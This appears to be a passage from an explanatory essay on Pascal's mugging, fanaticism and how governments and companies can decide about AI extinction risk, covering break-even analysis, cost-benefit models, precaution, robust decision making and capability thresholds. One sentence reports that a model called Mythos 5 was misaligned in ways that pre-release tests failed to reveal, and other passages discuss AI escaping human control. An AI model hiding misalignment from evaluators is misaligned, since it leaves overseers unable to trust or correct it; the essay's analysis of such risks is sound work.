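Pascal gives a better answer early in the dialogue, when he puts the chance that the mugger will return ten times the wallet's contents at one in 1,000, but the chance of 2,000 times the contents much lower. If the probability that a promise is kept falls at least as fast as the promised amount grows, a bigger promise never increases the expected value.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a justification for this reasoning. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of *N* others, so anyone's claim to be in that position should become less credible as *N* grows.

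However, good evidence may not be enough to overcome such a low starting probability. Suppose an astronomer discovers an asteroid heading for Earth and could save 100 trillion future people by raising the alarm. If the astronomer starts with a one in 100 trillion probability of having so much influence, evidence that favours the discovery by a billion to one increases that probability to only one in 100,000. The astronomer should clearly raise the alarm anyway.

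Lowering the probability as the stakes rise works better against a mugger, who can make up any number, than against concern about a hostile superintelligence, because the eight billion people it might kill already exist. The objection is stronger against the 100 trillion future lives, because counting them assumes that the present generation has extraordinary influence.

### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty doesn't depend on believing a stranger. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After about 700 trades, the ticket has a 50% chance of working. After 50,000,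 it promises 10^50,000 years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

Making a long series of trades can look insane even when each one, which gives up a little probability for a much larger prize, looks excellent. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for evaluating such trades must be timid, be reckless, or deny transitivity. Under a timid theory, a tiny loss of probability is sometimes not worth accepting, however much larger the prize becomes. Under a reckless theory, any certain good is worth giving up for a minute chance of something large enough. Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

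### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Monton also argues that people live only once, so they can't make enough long-shot bets for the rare wins to cover the losses. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) replies that the wins can average out across the countless people whose choices affect the world. This reply is less convincing for human extinction, which would affect everyone at once and leave nobody to make further bets.

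Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that a cut-off also makes decisions depend on how people describe the possibilities. Suppose you ignore anything less likely than one in a million, and AI could cause extinction in 100 separate ways, each with a probability of one in two million. You would ignore all 100, although together they amount to a risk of one in 20,000.

One repair is to ignore only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, up to a fixed total probability. Beckstead and Thomas show that this still gives strange results near the cut-off. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the cut-off would be no better than creating one with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the cut-off leads either to the long-shot bets it was supposed to prevent or to circular preferences.

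Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a more modest reason to ignore some tiny probabilities: evidence is usually too coarse to determine them. This fits the experiment in which a new answer format changed people's estimates of AI risk by almost six orders of magnitude. But if people cannot tell whether a risk is one in a billion or one in 10,000, they also cannot be sure it is low enough to ignore.

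### Putting a limit on value

Another way to resist the mugger is to deny that value can grow without limit. Suppose the value of *N* happy lives is:

V(*N*) = *N* ÷ (*N* + 10 billion)

No number of lives can be worth more than 1 on this scale. A one in 10 quadrillion chance of any number of lives is therefore worth at most 10⁻¹⁶. Saving one person in an otherwise empty world is worth about 10⁻¹⁰, which is more than the mugger's offer.

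Unfortunately, the value of saving people now depends on how many others exist. If there were no other happy lives, saving eight billion people would add 0.44. If distant galaxies already contained 100 trillion happy people, it would add only 0.000000008, about 55 million times less, even though the people on Earth would lose just as much by dying.

In another example from Beckstead and Thomas, a coin toss decides your future. With the first option, heads gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails an hour of misery. With the second, heads gives you 10⁸⁰ years and tails an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years already brings you close enough to the upper limit, you should choose the first option to avoid the extra second. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how bad things can get even harder to accept, because another miserable life does not seem to matter less when there are already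 many.

### Accepting long shots

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, the conclusion that the other answers try to avoid. In this technical sense, fanaticism is the view that for any certain good and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning is better if its finite prize is large enough. In Wilkinson's main example, $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is better, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

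Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson argues that intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

The most original argument for fanaticism involves the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose you reject fanaticism and think a safe option is at least as good as a long shot. You are also very uncertain how much good or bad happened in that civilisation, which your choice can't affect. With the right kind of uncertainty, the long shot gives at least as high a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total value across history, and a higher chance of reaching some totals, so it must be the better choice overall. You would then have to choose the long shot now, while knowing that you would stop preferring it if archaeologists established exactly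 what had happened, whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

Fanaticism also has strange consequences. For example, a gamble could have a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Every possible prize is finite, so someone who accepts fanaticism would exchange whatever they won for another try.

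Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and is right. It could use its resources to build a finite utopia, but if it were reckless, it would probably spend nearly all of them on research into infinite value and never stop.

Being unsure which moral theory is right may not keep you from being reckless. One popular approach is to weight each theory by how much you believe it. If a theory with a 1% weight allows unlimited value, so does the weighted total, and you become reckless too. Some philosophers avoid this by following only the theory they find most plausible. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, but they think it is fair to take that option more seriously given the drawbacks of the others.

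### Thorstad's challenge

The estimate of 100 trillion future lives depends on humanity lasting a million years if it survives AI. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who believe the risk of extinction is high should doubt this, because later dangers would probably destroy humanity long before then. If so, surviving this century would lead to far fewer future lives than the estimate suggests.

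Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) cites an Oxford estimate of nearly one in five for existential risk this century. A simplified calculation shows what follows if extinction risk is 20% in this century and every later one. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives, including this one, is:

0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4

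If people removed all of this century's risk, the expected number of centuries would rise from 4 to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The gain would be one century, or about ten billion lives, rather than 100 trillion. If the risk were 1% in every century, the expected number would rise from 99 to 100, again a gain of one century. Removing one century's risk is therefore no more valuable when the constant risk is higher.

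| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Gain from cutting this century's risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 0.05 centuries |
| 1% | 1% | 99 | 1 century |
| 20% | 0.01% | 8,000 | 100 centuries |

The last row shows the main reply, the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the present danger is exceptional and later centuries will be far safer. If it is true, the same reduction is worth 2,000 times as much as in the first row. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis lacks good support. Superintelligence might support it, because an aligned AI could protect people from other dangers, but superintelligence could also create new dangers in every later century. The claim that a single success would keep humanity safe for a million years needs an argument.

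*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that even a constant risk could be much lower than pessimists assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, which fellow economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect to survive about 1,000 more years at 0.1% a year, and about 10,000 at 0.01%. Someone who considers the two rates equally likely should expect 5,500 years, more than half of what the lower rate implies. A modest chance that humanity is fairly safe in the long run therefore restores much of the value of surviving now.

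Thorstad's argument is a good reason to distrust the most extreme figures, but the case for reducing the risk is still strong. Even in the first row of the table, 0.05 centuries is worth about 500 million lives. If we count only people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million of them in expectation, whatever happens in later centuries.

### When the risk from AI is Pascalian

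A 10% or 1% chance that AI kills everyone is too large to be a Pascalian case. People routinely insure against less likely disasters, and no practical cut-off for ignoring small probabilities would exclude it. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is about one in 260. Calling the argument a Pascal's mugging assumes that the probability is tiny, so someone who finds these estimates too high should dispute the evidence for them.

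The objection becomes serious at a probability of one in a billion. The expected loss among people alive today is then only eight deaths. Counting 100 trillion future lives raises it to 100,000, so the case for making extinction a high priority depends on totalism, a very long future and a willingness to act on tiny probabilities. But a figure that low is hard to justify, because even a small chance that the argument for it is flawed could raise the risk a great deal.

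No obvious line separates the two cases. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that people sensibly wear seat belts even though the risk on a single trip may be around one in a million. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that wearing a seat belt is a lifelong habit that reduces a much larger overall risk. It does not follow that people should make any sacrifice for a single one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit.

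### The chance of making a difference

Even when a risk is large, any one person may have only a tiny chance of changing the outcome. Suppose a $1 billion safety programme would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. Counting only people alive today, it would save eight million lives in expectation, at $125 each. If every dollar reduces the risk equally, a $2,000 donation has a one in 500 million chance of preventing extinction and saves 16 lives in expectation.

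A donor who ignores probabilities below one in a million would keep the money, and if all 500,000 donors reasoned this way, the programme would never happen. *Pascal's mugging*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares work on such causes to voting, which can be worthwhile even though a single vote rarely decides an election. The comparison is fair when people know roughly how their contributions add up, but weaker when nobody knows whether the programme would work at all.

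In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a mugger who exploits this uncertainty by appealing to research on existential risk. Suppose a stranger asks for $5 to prevent extinction, and you give the plan a one in a quadrillion chance of success. Counting only people alive today, the price is $625,000 for each expected life saved. Counting 100 trillion future people lowers it to $50, so a plan that is almost certainly useless looks cost-effective. The risk from AI might be as high as 10%, but the offer would still be Pascalian because the plan is so unlikely to work.

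A donation can also do harm, for example if safety research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. If the $2,000 donation has a 51% chance of reducing the risk by the amount calculated above and a 49% chance of increasing it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls from 16 lives to 0.32. The cost per life saved rises from $125 to $6,250. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that a malaria charity prevented a child's death for every $3,710 donated, so on these assumptions the money would do more good at that charity, even if the risk of human extinction is 10%.

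## Making decisions when the probability is disputed

Governments and companies have to decide how fast to develop AI long before anyone can settle the probability that it kills everyone. Suppose a government is considering whether to make developers wait a year before training a more capable system, so that safety researchers can catch up. Published estimates of the risk run from about one in 10,000 to more than 90%. The government could ignore all the estimates or look for a way to decide that doesn't require agreement on a number.

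### The case for ignoring the estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would ignore disputed estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Insurers predict a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers, or reference class, might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to classify. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Some argue that extinction by AI has no useful reference class, because extinct animals and the industrial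 revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics relates the size of an impact to its frequency and effects. The risk from AI depends on technology and government, for which no comparable theory exists. Some researchers predict when advanced AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, they cannot deduce from this who will control it.

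Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't think a good track record helps. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell confidently which was better using one common scoring rule, and about a trillion using the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore report a one in a million risk as 1% without anyone noticing.

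Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects. They object to using extinction probabilities to restrict what people may do, because a democratic government has to justify restrictions to the people they burden. They also doubt that officials know what the numbers mean. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

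### Every policy is a bet

Katja Grace answers this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it is already guessing about benefits and harms, whether or not it writes the guesses down. Grace thinks the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She considers the figures rough estimates and a reason for urgent study, and doesn't recommend acting on the exact numbers.

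Grace is right that letting the training go ahead is also a bet. Narayanan and Kapoor make one themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay pointed out that they can't dismiss all estimates of the risk and also be confident about which policies would raise it.

Their argument about the burden of proof is harder to answer. Free societies don't usually make people prove that an activity is harmless before starting it, but they do demand this of drug companies and nuclear operators, who could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Whether AI belongs with these exceptions depends on how plausible the danger is, so assigning the burden of proof still requires some judgement of probability.

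A government deciding whether to act needs to know how much its action would change the risk, which it can't learn from even a perfect estimate of p(doom). Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid heading for Earth, and engineers are certain to deflect it. The probability of extinction is then close to zero, but cancelling the deflection because the risk is so low would kill everyone.

### Break-even analysis

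Break-even analysis reverses the usual question and asks how high the probability would have to be to change the decision. For a one-year delay, if we count only the lives of people alive today:

break-even risk = deaths caused by waiting ÷ (share of the risk that waiting removes × 8 billion)

Suppose waiting a year removes a tenth of the extinction risk, and the new system would have produced medical advances that saved a million people during that year. Waiting then saves lives on balance if the risk is above 0.125%. If the system would instead have halved a worldwide death rate of 1% a year, it would have saved 40 million people, and waiting saves lives on balance only if the risk is above 5%.

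| Deaths caused by waiting | Waiting removes 10% of the risk | Waiting removes 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| 40 million | 5% | 50% |

If the break-even risk is 0.125%, the government hardly needs to know which estimate is right, because the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the AI experts' 3% and Hubinger's 10% are all above it, so waiting is better on any of them. If the break-even risk is 50%, all three estimates are below it, and going ahead is better. A better forecast would help if the break-even risk is 1.25%, which lies between the superforecasters' and experts' estimates, or 5%, which lies between the experts' and Hubinger's.

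The comparison is rough because the forecasts have different deadlines, and counting future generations would lower every figure in the table. The table still shows that two people who agree about the probability of extinction can disagree about the delay because one expects a year of safety research to achieve ten times as much as the other does.

### Putting a price on the risk

Cost-benefit analysis converts gains and losses into money. US government agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million. The economist Charles Jones applied that figure to AI. As Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates, removing a 1% risk of death is worth:

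1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

This is more than the country's annual output per person, about $85,000, but the money buys a better chance of living perhaps 40 more years, and people could spread the payments over the years before the danger arrives. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending against catastrophes.

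The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so how much to spend depends on how far the money can reduce it. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, the best policy is to spend 5.9% of GDP a year.

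Under some assumptions, the best policy is to spend nothing. This happens when the following product is below 1:

share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates × years until the danger × value of the removable risk, in years of GDP

In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the total risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and spending is a waste. Spending is also a waste if the risk is 1% but the money is only a fifth as effective, because the product is then 0.6. Jones ran the model 10 million times with varying assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

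Jones compares this spending with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his *Discussion* of the paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions the comparison, because in the pandemic both the deaths and the costs were clear. With AI, it is less obvious what the money would buy. Lashkari also points out that most proposals for making AI safer would affect its development too, so spending on safety is hard to separate from slowing AI down.

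The main cost of a delay is the benefit forgone. If waiting a year costs 1% of annual GDP, or $850 per person, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts each person's risk of death by at least 0.0085 percentage points. If the risk of extinction is 1%, that means removing at least 0.85% of the risk. If the new system would have raised economic growth from 2% to 10%, waiting costs about $6,800 per person in the first year alone and would have to remove at least 6.8% of the risk.

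In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting for economic growth of 10% instead of 2%. The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

| Value of an extra dollar to someone twice as rich | Acceptable risk for faster growth | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About half as much | 35% | 57% |
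| A quarter as much | 4.9% | 29% |
| An eighth as much | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If extra money soon stops mattering, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, 7.1% in the second row and 2.6% in the third. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, because they are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away. Placing more weight on future generations can also raise the acceptable risk. When Jones did so and assumed that AI would bring both infinite wealth and a halved death rate, the acceptable risk rose above 90%, since those generations would live longer too.

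These percentages are easy to misuse in arguments about delay because they compare adopting advanced AI with never having it, whereas waiting a year postpones the benefits and may reduce the danger. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of the model for non-economists, adds the option of a pause for safety work and shows that accounting for economic growth without advanced AI weakens the case for accepting high risks. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table suggests.

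### Precaution against catastrophe

The strictest version of the precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm until somebody proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects this version because it forbids every option, including regulation, which can do harm too. He defends a narrower version, under which regulators may take special measures to prevent a possible catastrophe when nobody can give it a reliable probability, provided that they consider what those measures cost and what new dangers they create.

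Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi ride that shows the appeal of caution. You are with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would of course refuse, and the decision is easy because five minutes are worth so little. If one of your relatives were having a heart attack, you might tell the driver to go. Developers who promise cures for cancer are in effect claiming that humanity's situation is like the second case, although they have not asked most people whether they accept the risk.

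Lashkari suggests a more formal rule for people who dislike unknown probabilities. They judge each action by its worst credible probability and choose the action with the least bad result. Suppose training the new system now carries an extinction risk of 0.1% to 20%, and training it in a year carries a risk of 0.05% to 15%. The rule compares 20% with 15% and favours waiting, unless the benefits lost by waiting a year are worth more than five percentage points of extinction risk.

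Under this rule, only the highest credible estimate matters, so the decision depends on which pessimists the government considers credible. Precaution also needs some limit on the stakes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a standard assessment of probability and severity would seem to give infinite severity. Taken literally, this would forbid every new model, however remote the danger, and recreate the problem of Pascal's mugging.

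Waiting is also risky, because a careless developer could build the system first while careful ones wait. If that raised the worst credible risk after a year's delay from 15% to 25%, the same rule would favour training now. Sunstein's version therefore supports a delay by all the leading developers much more strongly than one that a single country imposes on its own companies. A government can end a delay if the fears prove unfounded, whereas extinction is permanent. However, a country that loses its lead may not be able to regain it.

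### Choosing what works in every credible future

Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the probabilities or even on the model that should produce them. Planners who face this problem with climate change and natural disasters often use Robust Decision Making, which tests each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list it among the methods that could help with advanced AI, but note that its suitability is largely untested.

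The aim is to find an option that does tolerably well in every future, even if it is best in none. The following scores, out of 100, are invented to show how this might work for the delay.

| Option | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control and rivals would also wait | AI is hard to control and rivals would carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait a year regardless | 90 | 80 | 30 |
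| Prepare to wait, and do so if safety tests go badly and rivals agree | 95 | 75 | 40 |

In the second future, training now scores 40 points below the best option. Waiting regardless never scores more than 10 points below the best option, and the conditional plan never scores more than five below it. The government could therefore choose the conditional plan without deciding how likely each future is.

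But the result depends on which futures the government includes. Suppose AI is hard to control and rivals would wait, but the safety tests miss the problem. The conditional plan would then lead to training now and score 40, while waiting regardless would still score 80. If the table includes this future, waiting regardless becomes the more robust choice. Leaving it out would be a mistake, because Anthropic's tests before release failed to reveal how misaligned Mythos 5 was. Omitting a future has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so robust choice reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it.

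Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The reader who criticised their certainty added that policies should also help if the risk is high. Monitoring AI agents during cybersecurity tests meets both conditions, because the incidents of 2026 showed that it would protect real companies whether or not AI ever threatens humanity. A year's delay is harder to defend by this standard, because it would cause a real loss if the risk is negligible. It could still be the robust choice if that loss is small compared with what people could lose without the delay.

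### Risk limits in aviation and nuclear power

Some industries settle in advance how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues report that under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, while a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

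Several people have proposed a similar limit for AI. *Taking control*, a 2023 policy paper, recommended requiring developers of powerful AI to provide affirmative evidence that their models keep extinction risks below an acceptable threshold. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark and three students want companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton's doubtful figure for the risk that an atomic bomb would destroy the Earth.

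In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell reasons that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a current risk of about 0.1%. By the same standard, a 10% risk would be at least ten million times too high.

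Russell's limit is a reasonable statement of the risk people should be willing to accept, but no developer could show that a superintelligence meets it. Even a safety argument with a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong would leave far too much doubt. The limit would therefore in effect ban training a superintelligence until the evidence improves enormously. People who favour such a ban should defend the limit as a ban rather than as a routine safety standard.

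Nuclear engineers can estimate small risks because they know most of the ways a reactor can fail. The US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, for example, used fault trees to help estimate the probability of a catastrophic accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is much harder for advanced AI. Engineers can't list an advanced AI's failures in advance, because it can do many different things in settings that nobody has specified, and new abilities can quickly change the risk.

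### Why companies measure capabilities instead

Most AI companies' safety frameworks use capability thresholds. When a model can do something dangerous, such as significantly help someone make a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards or stop. Companies can test for such abilities today, but they would have to guess the probability that somebody will use them to cause a disaster.

The disadvantage of capability thresholds is that risk also depends on circumstances. The same model is more dangerous if criminals can easily get it and hospitals have weak computer security. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a threshold that ignores such circumstances also makes it hard to judge whether a safeguard is strict enough. Many companies compare a new model's risk only with a baseline, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier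 than the last, the tenth is more than two and a half times as risky as the starting model, although no single increase looked alarming.

A framework can also inadvertently exclude extinction by superintelligence. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers a catastrophe only if the company can identify how it would happen and describe at least one threat scenario that it can simulate. Its thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. These criteria keep the company from having to address every imaginable danger, but people who fear superintelligence expect it to find methods that nobody has described.

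In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues found that thresholds for intolerable AI risk were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI asks companies to estimate and model severe risks with "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define those methods, and researchers don't agree on what they are. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risks and their safeguards. It defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no maximum acceptable probability.

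Researchers are trying to estimate the missing probabilities. One method splits an attack into steps and estimates how much AI improves the attacker's chances at each. Another uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that the harm will exceed a set limit, and that estimate could trigger an audit or a pause. Researchers have applied both methods mainly to cyberattacks, where they can learn from past attacks. Extending them to a superintelligence would require the same disputed guesses as Carlsmith's six premises.

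Until then, a rough risk estimate could still help decide where to set a capability threshold. For instance, developers could agree to delay training a more capable system once their current one can do most AI research without human help, which is when Christiano expects progress to accelerate sharply. They could check whether a system had reached that threshold without agreeing on the probability of extinction. But they would still have to judge whether the threshold leaves enough time to act, and someone who expects a sudden jump in capabilities will want a much lower threshold than someone who expects gradual progress.
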